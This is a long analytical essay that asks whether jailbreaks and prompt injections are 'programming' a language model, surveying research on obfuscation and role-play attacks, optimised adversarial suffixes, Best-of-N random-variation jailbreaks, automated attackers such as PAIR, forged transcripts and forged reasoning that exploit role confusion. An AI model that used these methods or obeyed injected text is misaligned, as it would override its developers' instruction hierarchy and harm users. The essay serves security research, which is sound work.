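People began to talk about programming with prompts soon after OpenAI released the large language model GPT-3 in 2020. In *GPT 3*, an early collection of experiments, Gwern gave advice on "prompt programming" and explained that one "writes prompts to teach GPT-3 what one wants". In *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, Reynolds and McDonell (2021) took up the idea of "programming in natural language" and asked what the examples in a prompt do.

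Their main test was translation from French to English, scored with BLEU, which measures how closely a machine's translation matches a human one. On the larger of two GPT-3 models, a prompt in OpenAI's format with ten worked examples scored 27.9. A prompt that only named the two languages, with no examples, scored 33.3. Adding one example to that prompt lowered the score to 27.6, because the model tended to treat the example as part of a continuing story. Reynolds and McDonell concluded that examples often show the model which already learned task to perform, rather than teaching it anything.

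The experiment is small. On the smaller model, the bare prompt did slightly worse than ten examples in OpenAI's format. OpenAI had also reported a score of 38.3 with 64 examples. Reynolds and McDonell couldn't repeat that test, and all their own scores were lower. Still, it is hard to believe that anyone learns French from ten sentences, so their explanation is surely right for some tasks.

If so, a prompt may produce behaviour that is new to the conversation but that the model had already learned. This limits the attacker less than it might seem. Solar Designer's attack borrowed functions that were already in memory, and a model trained on much of the internet has a very large library to borrow from. But "general" then means only that the attacker can call on anything the model learned in training.

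A prompt can also change a model's behaviour without asking for anything. Berczi, Kim and colleagues, in *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, gave Meta's Llama 3.3 70B a series of harmless biographical facts about Hitler, written as questions and answers. After five to ten facts the model began to identify as Hitler, though nothing in the text told it to adopt a persona. Its alignment score on unrelated questions fell from about 92 to about 53.

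### One channel for everyone

Developers program their models much as everyone else does, by writing prompts. A system prompt is a set of instructions that a product's software puts before the user's text. Millière (2023), in *The Alignment Problem in Context*, describes system prompts as a use of in-context learning and gives the example of Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot. The New York Times reported a two-hour conversation in which Bing Chat wrote that it was in love with the reporter. Microsoft responded by adding a few sentences to the system prompt, including an instruction to refuse to discuss sentience, which made the chatbot behave much better.

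*Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* (2023) proposes using examples in the prompt either to attack a model or to defend it. The attacker doesn't have to be the user. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 453*, lists ways of attacking AI agents, which are models connected to software that lets them take actions such as browsing the web. These attacks include planting false statements in the document collections an agent searches and tampering with the examples it learns from in context.

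Markers separate the developer's instructions from the rest of the text, but the model still has to infer the role of each piece of text from tokens, and it can get this wrong. Researchers whom Willison (2026) quotes call this problem "role confusion". They found that an edit almost invisible to a person could completely change how a model perceived a text's role, and they expect defence against prompt injection to remain a game of whack-a-mole unless models achieve "genuine role perception". If a model could reliably recognise the developer's text and give it priority, it would matter much less that everything arrives in one sequence.

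### Attacks carried over from computer security

In *Exploiting Programmatic Behavior of LLMs*, Kang, Li and colleagues (2023) made the most direct comparison with exploits. They argued that models become more like ordinary programs as they get better at following instructions. They compared four of a model's abilities to the gadgets of return-oriented programming: joining pieces of text, assigning a value to a variable, following steps in order, and choosing between steps depending on a condition. An attacker can chain these abilities together.

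They then adapted three kinds of attack from computer security:

- *Obfuscation* disguises the words that a filter looks for.
- *Indirection* splits the request into harmless-looking parts, which the model puts back together.
- *Virtualization* places the request inside a fictional scenario.

Kang and colleagues attacked OpenAI's models and the defences around them as they were at the beginning of 2023. An attack succeeded if it got past the filters on prompts and outputs and the model didn't give a useless answer such as a refusal. They wrote five requests in each of five categories and tried every request with no attack and with each attack separately. The table shows how many of the five requests in each category got through.

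| Category | No attack | Obfuscation | Indirection | Virtualization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Conspiracy theories | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Phishing | 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Scams | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Fake product promotion | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

These figures are less impressive than they look, because 13 of the 25 requests got through with no attack. The defences blocked the other 12. Obfuscation and virtualization each got all of those through, and indirection got 11. Kang and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may not have regarded scams and fake promotion as malicious. Their results are good evidence that the filters of early 2023 were weak, but little evidence of how a well-defended model would fare.

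They also estimated that a model could write a scam email for between $0.0064 and $0.016, compared with about $0.10 for a person. The human figure is a rough estimate based on call-centre wages and the length of a typical call. The model's figure covers generating the text once an attack works, but not the labour of finding one.

They also didn't test whether better instruction-following makes a model easier to attack, since they didn't report success rates for different models. They did compare the quality of the output. Human raters gave ChatGPT's opening scam emails an average of 4.42 out of 5 for convincingness, while three less capable models scored between 1.66 and 2.26. More capable models made the attacks more worthwhile, but not necessarily easier. Later experiments, including work on many-shot jailbreaking, directly addressed whether such models are easier to attack.

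Kang and colleagues used the comparison with programs to suggest that a filter which reads the prompt without running the model can't stop every attack. In general, the only way to find out what a sufficiently complex program will do is to run it. A filter could avoid this problem by rejecting everything it can't analyse, as LangSec recommends, but it would also have to reject a good deal of ordinary English, which customers want the model to accept.

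### Why the developer may have to leave it open

The claim that a developer could not secure the model without losing the product comes mainly from the philosopher Millière. He argues that in-context learning makes language models useful but also makes them hard to align, that is, to keep their behaviour within chosen norms. His explanation for this would also fill the gap left by the argument's premises.

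Developers train a model by adjusting its weights to reduce its errors. Millière draws on research suggesting that something similar happens when a model reads a prompt. The model forms a temporary objective from the examples in the prompt and improves its predictions accordingly, while its weights stay the same. If this is right, a prompt full of harmful examples works like a short course of retraining and could undo some of the model's safety training. Millière cites an experiment in which other researchers actually retrained a model on only 100 harmful question-and-answer pairs, after which it broke its rules in over 99% of tests.

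Many jailbreaks contain no examples. He suggests, more tentatively, that these work because an invented character or scenario triggers an objective the model can already form. He adds that developers train models to be both helpful and harmless, and that an attacker can make these aims conflict by making a refusal look unkind.

Millière acknowledges that most of the evidence for this mechanism comes from toy models and may not carry over to real ones. Another difficulty is that if text in the prompt works like retraining, the developer's text does too, so we can't predict from the mechanism alone whether the developer or the attacker will win. Millière answers that a longer context window gives the attacker more room, and that better safety training only means the attacker needs a longer prompt.

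Millière's conclusion is also more cautious than the premise it supports. He calls the problem "intrinsically difficult to solve" without severely undermining what models can do. He allows that the link between usefulness and vulnerability might disappear in larger models, though he saw no compelling evidence that it would. A developer would only need to make in-context learning fail for certain requests or for text from certain sources, not remove it altogether. Millière gives good reasons to expect this to be hard, but he doesn't prove that it is impossible.

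### The parts of a weird machine and of a model

The comparison can be made part by part, and some parts match much better than others.

| Weird machine | Counterpart in a language model | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Intended machine | A model that does what the developer permits and refuses the rest | No one has written down all its states and rules |
| Weird state | A context in which safety training no longer holds | Any sequence of tokens is valid input, so nothing marks such a context as unintended |
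| Entry into a weird state | The part of a prompt that gets the model to comply | It needs no memory error or hardware fault |
| Weird instruction | A request, example or role that reliably changes the output | It may work only some of the time, and a small change of wording can alter its effect |
| Program | The attacker's text | Its effect depends on everything else in the context |
| Memory | The context window | The model can reread it, but only the software around the model can make it last |
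| Security property | A rule such as "never help anyone build a weapon" | People disagree about what counts as breaking it |
| Exploit | A jailbreak or prompt injection that breaks the rule | The same text may fail on the next attempt |

The weird state is the weakest part of the analogy. On the password server, Dullien could tell a weird state from a sane one by looking at memory, before any secret leaked. With a model, people usually recognise the supposed weird state only because the output is bad. Kang and colleagues write that a fictional scenario can "boot" a model into a new state, and they compare this to FORCEDENTRY, the iPhone exploit that built a computer inside an image decoder. But FORCEDENTRY had to corrupt the decoder's memory before its computer could do any damage, whereas a fictional scenario corrupts nothing. A novelist might type the same scenario for honest reasons.

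### Instructions in ordinary language

The claim is persuasive because attackers learn to use the two machines differently. On Dullien's weird machine, they have to work out for themselves what a set of awkward instructions does, whereas a model takes instructions in ordinary language, and millions of people find out every day what those instructions do.

Reynolds and McDonell, discussing honest users, write that prompting draws on "an inexhaustible number of functions we know intimately but don't have names for", so we have already learned the hardest part of it. The same is true of attackers. Kang and colleagues wrote each of their prompts in fewer than ten attempts and say this took no special expertise. Hurley (2025), in *LLM hackers have a way with words*, reports on attacks that use verse and other wordplay instead of code.

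However, someone who knows a language well may still be unable to predict what a model will do with it. Reynolds and McDonell also warn that natural language is much less predictable than a programming language, and they think an exact theory of prompting would be about as hard to write as an exact theory of physics. A model might continue a text as any of a great many writers would, so a good prompt has to rule out unwanted continuations. Some text also has effects that nobody could guess from its meaning, as Berczi and colleagues found with their biographical facts. An attacker has to discover these effects by experiment, as on Dullien's machine.

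Ordinary language helps most with the payload, since asking for a fraudulent email is about as easy as asking for an honest one. The part of a jailbreak that gets the model to comply is harder to write, because developers try to block it. After Kang and colleagues reported their attacks, OpenAI updated its models and many of the original prompts failed, although modified versions still worked. Prompt injection may be easier, since the attacker's task is often one the model would do for its user anyway.

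## The view that attacks are lucky inputs found by search

Modified versions of Kang and colleagues' prompts still worked after OpenAI's update, and this has a simpler explanation than that the attackers were programming the model. A model is a function fitted to a limited number of examples, and such functions make mistakes. If the mistakes are scattered among the possible inputs, correcting a few leaves many others. An attacker who keeps trying will find one without needing to understand the model.

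On this view, a jailbreak is a lucky input. The idea comes from research on image classifiers, where people had been finding such inputs for about a decade before anyone attacked a chatbot.

### Mistakes in image classifiers

An attacker who has a classifier's weights can make an adversarial example with the same kind of gradient search that Elsayed and colleagues used to find their frames. Here the search adjusts the pixels of a photograph to increase the classifier's error. Each change may be too small to see, but a photograph has many thousands of pixels, and together the changes can move it across the classifier's boundary between two labels.

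These mistakes were common and oddly regular. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reviews research showing that a single pattern of changes can make a classifier misclassify many images, and that an adversarial example made for one network often works on another. One theory is that classifiers rely on "non-robust features", patterns that help predict the label but that a tiny change to the image can disrupt. If so, networks trained on similar data would share many of their mistakes.

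Nobody has found a good defence against these attacks. In *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, a talk on his work with Zou, Kolter (2023) said that ten years of research on the problem in computer vision had made very little progress. The defences made classifiers perform so much worse that nobody was willing to use them.

### A suffix that nobody would write

Zou and colleagues wanted the equivalent for chatbots, a string of tokens that would make a model comply with a harmful request when added to the end of it. Text is harder to search than images because an attacker can't change a token slightly, as they can a pixel's brightness. There are also about 10^90 possible suffixes of 20 tokens with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Safety training could cover only a tiny fraction of them, which is a large part of the case for viewing attacks as lucky inputs.

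The search needs a number to reduce. Zou and colleagues based theirs on the opening words of a compliant answer. If x is the request followed by the suffix, and y is an opening that agrees to the request, the search tries to minimise

L = −log p(y | x).

The loss L falls as the model becomes more likely to open its answer with the target words, which agree to the request. The attacker doesn't have to specify the rest of the answer, because a model that has begun by agreeing usually goes on to do what it agreed to. In each round, the model's gradients roughly indicate which replacement tokens would lower L. The search tests a batch of single replacements, keeps the best one and begins another round.

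To find a suffix that would work for many requests, the researchers ran the search on 25 at once, then tested the result on 100 others. The suffix found for Vicuna 7B worked on 98% of the new requests, and one from a separate search for Llama 2 7B Chat worked on 84%. Both are small open models.

They also searched for suffixes on four open models at once, then copied them into commercial chatbots whose weights they had never seen. The table shows the percentage of 388 harmful requests that succeeded.

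| Model | Request alone | One suffix | Three suffixes joined together | At least one of these four suffixes worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8 | 47.4 | 79.6 | 86.6 |
| GPT-4 | 8.0 | 29.1 | 24.2 | 46.9 |
| Claude 1 | 0.0 | 37.6 | 38.4 | 47.9 |
| Claude 2 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0 | 36.1 | 14.4 | 66.0 |

Kolter said that nobody knew why the suffixes transferred. Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers, which may explain the transfer to GPT-3.5 but not the transfer to PaLM 2. Kolter thought the most likely cause was that all the models had learned the same non-robust features from similar text. Zou and colleagues found that running the search for too long made the suffixes less effective on other models, probably because the suffixes had overfitted to the models used in the search.

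Most of a suffix looks like fragments of unrelated sentences, though some suffixes contain meaningful phrases. One included a rough request for the kind of opening the search was meant to produce. Kolter reported that the search also rediscovered a trick people had found by hand.

Some early success rates should be treated with caution. Zou and colleagues say they counted an answer as a success if it made a reasonable attempt at the request. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) counted any answer that contained no phrase from a list of refusals, so even nonsense could count as a success. It attributed this rule to Zou and colleagues.

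### Ten thousand tries

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) describes a search that uses no gradients. A program takes one harmful request, makes small random changes to its spelling and capitalisation, sends it to the model and checks the answer. If the model refuses, the program tries again with new random changes, up to N times.

They used 159 requests from a standard test set. When they sent each request once, unaltered, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6%. With up to 100 variations of each request, they succeeded on 41% of the requests, and with up to 10,000 they succeeded on 78%. They succeeded on 89% against OpenAI's GPT-4o, also with up to 10,000 variations.

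The success rate followed a regular curve. If ASR is the share of requests on which at least one of N tries succeeds, then

−log(ASR) = aN^(−b),

where a and b are constants for each model. The two results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet give a ≈ 3.2 and b ≈ 0.277. For 1,000 tries, the right-hand side is about 0.47, so the formula predicts a success rate of e^(−0.47), or about 62%. Reaching 95% would take about 3 million tries. Hughes and colleagues tested the formula by fitting it to the first 1,000 tries and predicting the result at 10,000. For text, their predictions were off by 4.4 percentage points on average.

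A lottery could produce a curve of this shape. Suppose that each variation of a request succeeds with probability p. The chance of at least one success in N tries is then

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If p, the chance that a single try succeeds, is 1%, an attacker who makes a hundred tries has a 63% chance of at least one success. If p is 0.01%, a hundred tries give only a 1% chance, and the attacker needs 10,000 to reach 63%. In a test set that mixes easy and hard requests, attacks usually succeed on the easy ones first, so the overall success rate keeps rising, but more and more slowly. Repeated tries can produce this pattern without the attacker programming anything.

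Other results suggest that successful attacks are lucky. When Hughes and colleagues resent prompts that had worked, the same text succeeded again only 15% to 46% of the time, depending on the model. They found no significant relation between the content of a request and the changes that worked on it. When they showed models lists of successful and unsuccessful prompts, the models' descriptions of the two lists didn't differ.

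Luck plays a part in which input is tried, as well as in the random way a model picks its next token. On three leading models, trying random variations of each request succeeded on 3.5 to 22 times as many requests as repeating it unchanged the same number of times. The attack also kept most of its effectiveness when Hughes and colleagues nearly eliminated the randomness in the model's token choices. We would expect these results if the model's mistakes were scattered among the inputs.

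### What later work has changed

Developers have long since replaced the models in these experiments. More recent work still treats attacks as random draws but questions the power law. Biroli (2026) argues in *Escaping Alignment* that the exponent is not fixed. Biroli measured the failure rate, 1 − ASR, which is close to −log(ASR) when most attacks succeed. Its exponent rose from 0.1 at two tries to more than 2 somewhere between a hundred and a thousand tries.

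Biroli's alternative describes each model with five numbers for how hard its requests are on average, how much random variations help, and how much both differ between requests. With data from at most 100 variations per request, it predicted the failure rate at up to 10,000 variations to within about 23% on two models. If the exponent rises with N, a fixed power law underestimates how often an attacker succeeds after many tries. Hughes and colleagues had also found that their forecasts were too low for the models that proved easiest to break. If Biroli is right and the same holds for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the estimate of 3 million tries is too high. But he tested only open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and mostly added noise to the model's internal representation of the text, not to its spelling.

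*Babel* (2026) offers another statistical explanation, in which random variations disguise a request to different degrees, so more tries are more likely to produce a strong disguise.

Biroli also found that a variation's success may look like luck only because the attacker can't see the odds. He recorded the model's internal activity after it had read a variation but before it had written anything. A linear formula applied to that activity explained 69% of the differences in how well variations of the same request worked. The variation has therefore largely set the odds of success before the model starts to answer.

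Some of the successes found by search may be judging errors, and the more attempts an attack makes, the more chances there are for such errors. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), repeating unchanged requests appeared to succeed 100% of the time when the check looked only for refusal phrases, but 50% of the time under a stricter judge. In Biroli's data for one model, a blind human check found that only 14% of the answers flagged by his main automated judge were harmful, compared with 79% of those flagged by a stricter one.

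### Four tests

On both views, attackers search for inputs that work. The views differ on whether the search gives the attacker a program they can alter and build on, or only an input that worked.

No author seems to have proposed a way to tell the two apart. The four tests below extrapolate from the three steps that Bratus and colleagues gave for building an exploit, and do not appear in their essay.

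1. *Can the attacker change the payload without a new search?* The last of the three steps is to combine inputs and primitives into a program. Someone with a working buffer overflow can replace one piece of shellcode with another.
2. *Do parts combine?* This also comes from the last step. A gadget that loads a value and one that adds can together do a sum.
3. *Is the effect predictable?* The middle step is to reduce the target's behaviour to primitives the attacker can isolate and control. Bratus and colleagues accept exploits that work only with some minimum probability, so an attack can pass without working every time.
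4. *Does the attacker know why it works?* The process begins with identifying the structure in the target that lets crafted input change its state.

| Test | Optimised suffix | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|
| Payload | Passes on the models used in the search | Fails, since each request needs its own search |
| Combination | Mixed | Passes as a method, but not shown for single variations |
| Predictability | Good on the models used in the search, poor on others | Good for a large set of requests, poor for any one prompt |
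| Explanation | Mostly fails | Fails |

The suffix handles the payload best, because the attacker can write a new request in plain English without changing the suffix. Like Elsayed and colleagues' frame of pixels, the suffix changes how the model treats the rest of the input. Best-of-N has no comparable reusable component. Hughes and colleagues tried several ways to find one alteration of an audio recording that would work across requests, and all of them failed.

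It is harder to judge whether suffixes combine the way gadgets do. Joining three suffixes raised the success rate on GPT-3.5 from 47.4% to 79.6% but lowered it on GPT-4 and PaLM 2. Zou and colleagues found that GPT-4 more often failed to interpret the input when the suffix was longer, and responded with a request for clarification. An attacker can work out what a chain of gadgets will do from what each gadget does, but has to test a combination of suffixes to learn its effect.

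Best-of-N combines well with other attacks. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, adding a long prefix of examples cut the number of tries needed for a 74% success rate from about 6,000 to 274, though the prefix alone succeeded on only 6.3% of requests. *Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combined repeated tries with a structured way of re-expressing the request. The combination got past a published defence on 15% to 67% of requests, depending on the model, while neither part alone reached 5%. Counting only answers with operationally useful detail, the range fell to between 1% and 24%. The paper also cites a 2026 experiment on pairs of text transformations, in which most pairs did no better than their parts. The successful combinations here mainly pair a search method with something to search over. This makes the search more efficient, but it doesn't show that two successful inputs can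 be combined into a third.

### Exploit writers search too

A defender of the programming view can reply that exploit writers also spend much of their time searching. They feed software large amounts of malformed input to find bugs, and they use tools that search a program's memory for gadgets. In 2011 Bratus and colleagues had no theory of how to find the structures an exploit needs. If finding an attack by search meant that it wasn't programming, most exploits wouldn't count as programming either.

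A universal suffix, once found, also behaves much like a weird instruction. On Vicuna, it reliably makes the model comply, whatever the request. The request plays the same role as the payload in a classic buffer overflow. The suffix is only one instruction, but it is very useful, like a library function that runs any command it receives.

This reply is convincing for the suffix on the models used in the search. It is much weaker for Claude 2, where four suffixes together worked on only 2.1% of requests. It fails for Best-of-N, because the text the attacker finds will probably not work again on the same request, let alone on a different one.

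Exploit writers usually know why their exploits work, but even someone with a working suffix lacks that knowledge. If an update moves a program's code to a new address, an exploit writer who has it can find the new address and change a few bytes, but someone whose suffix stops working can only search again. That may be enough, since Kolter expected that an attacker with access to the weights could find another suffix after the developer had trained the model to resist the old one. The lucky-input view predicts a large supply of replacements, but such a supply doesn't count against the programming view, because Dullien also thought that a single flaw probably allows infinitely many exploits.

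Kolter used both descriptions. He had helped build the search, but when discussing models that process text from strangers, he compared tokens to bytecode, the compact instructions that a virtual machine executes, and warned against "running your token VM on untrusted byte code". The two descriptions are compatible if search finds the part of the input that gets the model to comply, and the program is then written in ordinary language.

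### When the search produces readable text

*SoK* (Rababah, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks on prompts, distinguishes meaning-level attacks, which take a person considerable time to write, from token-level attacks, which take many queries. Automated attackers blur this division by using one language model to write readable attacks on another. In the best-known method, PAIR, the attacking model writes a prompt and revises it based on the target's response, without access to the target's weights. According to the survey, PAIR works less well against models with strong safety training, and people have to adjust it by hand for those models.

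Hughes and colleagues adapted PAIR to look for a readable opening that would work in front of any request. GPT-4o wrote the openings, tested each on four requests at a time and revised it for up to 30 rounds. Searches on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, using text and audio, produced 164 openings that had worked on at least three of their four requests. But on the full set of text requests, the best opening worked on 37.7% and the average one on 5.4%. The method didn't work on Claude models with text.

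These openings do better than Best-of-N on the payload test because the attacker can put a new request after the same opening, although most openings then fail. They do little better on explanation, since readable text can evidently succeed for reasons its readers can't identify. Hughes and colleagues could read every opening, but when they looked for features that explained why most worked better as speech than as text, they found no clear pattern.

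The attacker doesn't need to generate new text. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) tests programs that choose from a library of ready-made, readable jailbreaks and learn which ones to favour. When only the ten weakest jailbreaks were left in the library, the best program still succeeded about 50% of the time across 15 models, compared with about 20% for a naive selection method.

Such an attacker fails the fourth test completely, but so does anyone who downloads an exploit and runs it without reading the code, and the exploit is still a program. So we can't tell from the attacker's ignorance whether an attack is a program. It is more useful to check whether the attack also works on a new request and whether its effect is predictable. The automatically written openings do much worse on both than the suffix on Vicuna.

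## The view that the model is working as designed

A model that follows an injected instruction may be working as designed. Developers train language models to follow instructions written in text, and an injected instruction is text. The explanations that attackers program a model or stumble on its mistakes both seem to imply that something inside the model has gone wrong.

Dullien's definitions make this objection precise. In slides from a talk, Dullien (2011) assumed that every valid state of a program is secure, so security fails only when an attacker corrupts memory. A hostile prompt doesn't corrupt anything, and the software that runs a model calculates the likelihood of each possible next token as correctly for a jailbreak as for any other prompt. If that software is the intended machine, every prompt leaves it in a sane state and the attacker has no weird machine to program. The attacker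 also has no security property to break, because the intended machine only calculates likelihoods and isn't meant to refuse anything.

### Whistling into the telephone

If there is no hidden computer, the attacks need another explanation. Schneier, in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024), blames a fault much older than language models, which is that data and commands share the same path. In the 1960s, anyone who played a 2,600-hertz tone into an AT&T payphone could make free calls, and the hacker John Draper noticed that a toy whistle from a cereal box produced it. AT&T could change the tones or try to keep them secret, but commands to the telephone switch still travelled along the same path as callers' voices. The problem lasted until the 1980s, when the Signalling System 7 standard moved the commands to a separate channel.

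Schneier finds the same mixing of data with commands in buffer overflows, attacks that slip commands into a database query, and prompt injection. Draper's attack on the telephone network fits the working-as-designed view best, because the switch already responded to certain tones and he played one. Likewise, an email assistant that forwards messages to a stranger is using an ordinary function for the wrong person.

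But Schneier's explanation is compatible with the weird machine, since the buffer overflow is a standard example of both. Mixing data with commands explains how an outsider's text comes to control anything, and the weird machine describes what the outsider can then do. Some weird machines don't depend on this mixing. After the bit flip on Dullien's password server, the server treated a secret as a password and a password as a link, but it never treated data as an instruction.

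AT&T's remedy, separating the data path from the control path, is hard to copy in a language model because people want what the model reads to change what it does. Schneier calls this "a feature, not a bug". He expects defences to be piecemeal for now, but thinks some researcher will eventually work out how to separate the two paths.

### A forged transcript

Thomas (2025), in *Why smart instruction-following makes prompt injection easier*, blames two qualities that developers worked hard to produce for making prompt injection easier. He starts with a trick for making a chatbot from a model that only continues text. He introduced the text as the transcript of a conversation between a user and a helpful bot, and the model supplied the bot's next line. This worked with one of OpenAI's later GPT-3 models but not with its predecessors.

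In March 2023 Thomas tried something similar on ChatGPT. He asked it to think of a number from one to five for him to guess. His next message contained a guess followed by several invented turns of conversation, in which the bot told him he had won. He then asked whether he had won, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered yes. On 12 November 2025 the same text still worked on GPT-5 and Claude.

Thomas thinks that capable models recognise a conversation even when its format differs from the one they were trained on, and that helpful models go along with it. Special tokens that mark the start and end of a message don't prevent this. However, the test is very gentle. The models may never have picked a number, so perhaps nothing in the context contradicted the forgery, and a person might have played along too. When Thomas used the same trick in 2023 to ask for terrible legal advice, ChatGPT soon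 refused.

### How models tell who is speaking

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), whom Willison quoted on role confusion, tested this kind of explanation by looking inside models. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, they studied the tags that mark each part of a model's input with a role. The five common roles are system, user, assistant, tool (for web pages and other outside data) and reasoning (for the working notes that many models write before they answer).

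In an online summary of the paper, Ye and colleagues explain that these tags began as a formatting trick. Users of GPT-3 typed labels such as "User" and "Assistant" to get an answer instead of a continuation. With ChatGPT, software began to insert the labels as tags that users couldn't type, so on a hosted service the tag is the only sign of a text's origin that an attacker can't forge.

To find out whether models rely on it, Ye and colleagues built what they call role probes. They took passages of ordinary web text and wrapped each one in all five tags in turn. They then trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from the model's internal activity at each token. Because the passages were identical apart from the tags, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. For any token t, it gives a score such as

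CoTness(t) = P(reasoning | h_t),

where h_t is the model's internal activity at that token. "CoT" is short for chain of thought, another name for the reasoning. The corresponding score for user text is Userness.

They first applied the probes to a harmless conversation about gardening, using OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. With the correct tags, the model's reasoning had an average CoTness of 85%, and the other text scored 5% or less. When they removed all the tags, the reasoning still scored 83%. When they put the whole conversation inside user tags, the reasoning had a CoTness of 85% and a Userness of only 2%. So the writing style had much the same internal effect as the tag, and it outweighed the tag when the two conflicted. In a larger test on four models, text written by users kept a Userness of 76% to 88% inside tool tags, where prompt injections usually arrive.

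They also devised an attack to exploit this. Another language model wrote false reasoning in the target's style, concluding that the request was allowed, and the attacker placed it in a user message or a web page. They tried each attack once. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded against six OpenAI models.

| Test | Without forged reasoning | With forged reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests to two gpt-oss models and o4-mini | 0–4% | Over 80% |
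| Harmful requests to three GPT-5 models | 0–4% | 17–52% |
| A web page telling an agent to upload a private file | 0–2%, but 26% for gpt-oss-20b | 56–70% |

The figures without forged reasoning for harmful requests come partly from OpenAI's own reports on its models.

Forgeries with absurd reasons succeeded 60% of the time, almost as often as those with plausible reasons (63%). Style mattered much more. When Ye and colleagues had the forgeries reworded to keep the argument but remove the typical phrasing, success fell from 61% to 10%. Across 626 attempts, the forgeries with the lowest CoTness succeeded 9% of the time and those with the highest 90%.

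A more ordinary injection followed the same pattern. They placed one fixed command inside 212 different framings, some of which simply claimed that the text came from the user. Over 1,000 attempts, the success rate rose from 2% where the command had the lowest Userness to 70% where it had the highest. The probes measured Userness before the model had written anything.

These results support Thomas's explanation but weaken the larger claim that the model is working as designed. The developers intended the tags to determine who was speaking, but the models learned to rely largely on style instead. The results also complicate the comparison with the telephone. Language models have no separate channel for commands, but they have a reliable label and give it too little weight, somewhat as if AT&T had installed its new signalling system and the switches had kept responding to whistles.

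### Is the problem unsolvable?

News coverage made the paper sound more final than it is. According to *A fundamental flaw leaves LLMs strikingly vulnerable to attack* (MIT Technology Review, 2026), the researchers argue that it is impossible to make language models fully secure. Ye told the magazine there was "a real probability" that the problem was "fundamentally unsolvable". Willison also took the paper to confirm that models can't reliably separate their own text from untrusted input.

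The paper doesn't prove that a clean separation of roles is impossible. Ye and colleagues list how design and training could achieve one as an open question. They probed four models with 20 to 120 billion parameters and leave larger ones to future work. Experiments like these can show that current training methods failed to teach some models to rely on the tags, but they can't show that every method would fail.

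Their case against the current defences is stronger. A model can resist an injection because it recognises where the text came from, or because the text resembles an attack from its training. *The Illusion of Role Separation* (2025) had already raised the concern that defences teach models to memorise known triggers. Ye and colleagues cite research in which human attackers nearly always succeeded against models with almost perfect scores on standard tests, as we would expect if the models had mostly memorised attacks.

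They add that memorising attacks has a drawback even when it works. A model that treats every request to upload a file as suspicious will also hesitate when its owner asks for an upload. A model that distrusts anything resembling its own reasoning must also distrust its real reasoning. This seems to have happened. In their online summary, Ye and colleagues report that the leading closed models now mostly resist forged reasoning, apparently because they have learned to doubt whether a passage sounds like their own thinking. The weakness behind the attack may remain.

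Florian Tramèr, a computer scientist at ETH Zürich, told MIT Technology Review that leading models are now much harder to attack by prompt injection, but that this may not be enough for highly sensitive uses. *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, an essay on Schneier's website, calls prompt injection "an unsolvable problem" but later concedes that nobody knows whether a model can be made immune to it.

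The evidence supports calling the problem unsolved and doubting that more training of the current kind will give a guarantee. Calling it unsolvable would require an argument that covers every way of building a model. Even a complete solution to role confusion would not stop some attacks, because many jailbreaks come from users who are not pretending to be anyone else.

### What developers say they intended

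The objection that a model has no weird states depends on defining the intended machine as the software that calculates likelihoods. Developers plainly intend more than that. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave, and Anthropic has published a constitution for its Claude models.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command, which gives each policy and instruction a level of authority so that the model can resolve conflicts between them. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the order in an earlier version as platform, developer, user, guideline and, last, untrusted text. An assistant that obeys a command hidden in an email reverses this order by putting untrusted text first. Its training may have produced this behavior, but OpenAI didn't intend it.

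OpenAI also admits that its production models do not yet fully reflect the specification. This is close to Dullien's picture of software as a faulty imitation of an intended machine. Publishing the specification also partly answers the complaint by Paykin and colleagues that the intended machine exists only in a programmer's head.

The Model Spec still only partly specifies the intended machine, because it is written in prose, covers goals that can conflict, and may leave out details in its public version. Many different machines would satisfy it, each handling the unspecified cases differently. It is therefore sensible to count something as a security property only if it holds for all of those machines. "Never reveal this number" can pass that test, but "Never help anyone do harm" can't, at least until somebody settles what counts as help and as harm.

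### An assistant with a secret

A rule about a number is clear enough for a game like the one Dullien used for the password server. This version is an adaptation for a chatbot and doesn't appear in his paper:

1. The attacker prepares a program that will send messages to an assistant and read its replies.
2. The developer picks a 32-bit number at random and puts it in the system prompt, with an instruction to reveal nothing about it.
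3. The attacker's program talks to the assistant for as long as it likes.
4. The program submits up to n guesses to a referee outside the model, and wins if one of them is right.

The intended assistant can discuss anything else, but its replies never depend on the number. However long the conversation lasts, the attacker learns nothing and has to guess blindly, so

probability of winning ≤ n / 2^32.

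Suppose that some prompt makes the real assistant print the number at once. The attacker then wins every time with one guess, while the bound allows a chance of only about 1 in 4.3 billion. The security property is therefore false, and anyone can confirm this by running the prompt. This is true whether the attacker wrote the prompt carefully, found it by random search or forged some reasoning.

The referee is there because an assistant can give a secret away without printing it. Suppose it truthfully answers k yes-or-no questions about the number. Those answers can form at most 2^k different sequences, and the attacker can try n guesses after each sequence, so the best possible chance rises to

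n × 2^k / 2^32,

up to a maximum of 1. One honest answer about whether the number is even doubles the attacker's chance. Thirty-two well-chosen questions reveal the whole number.

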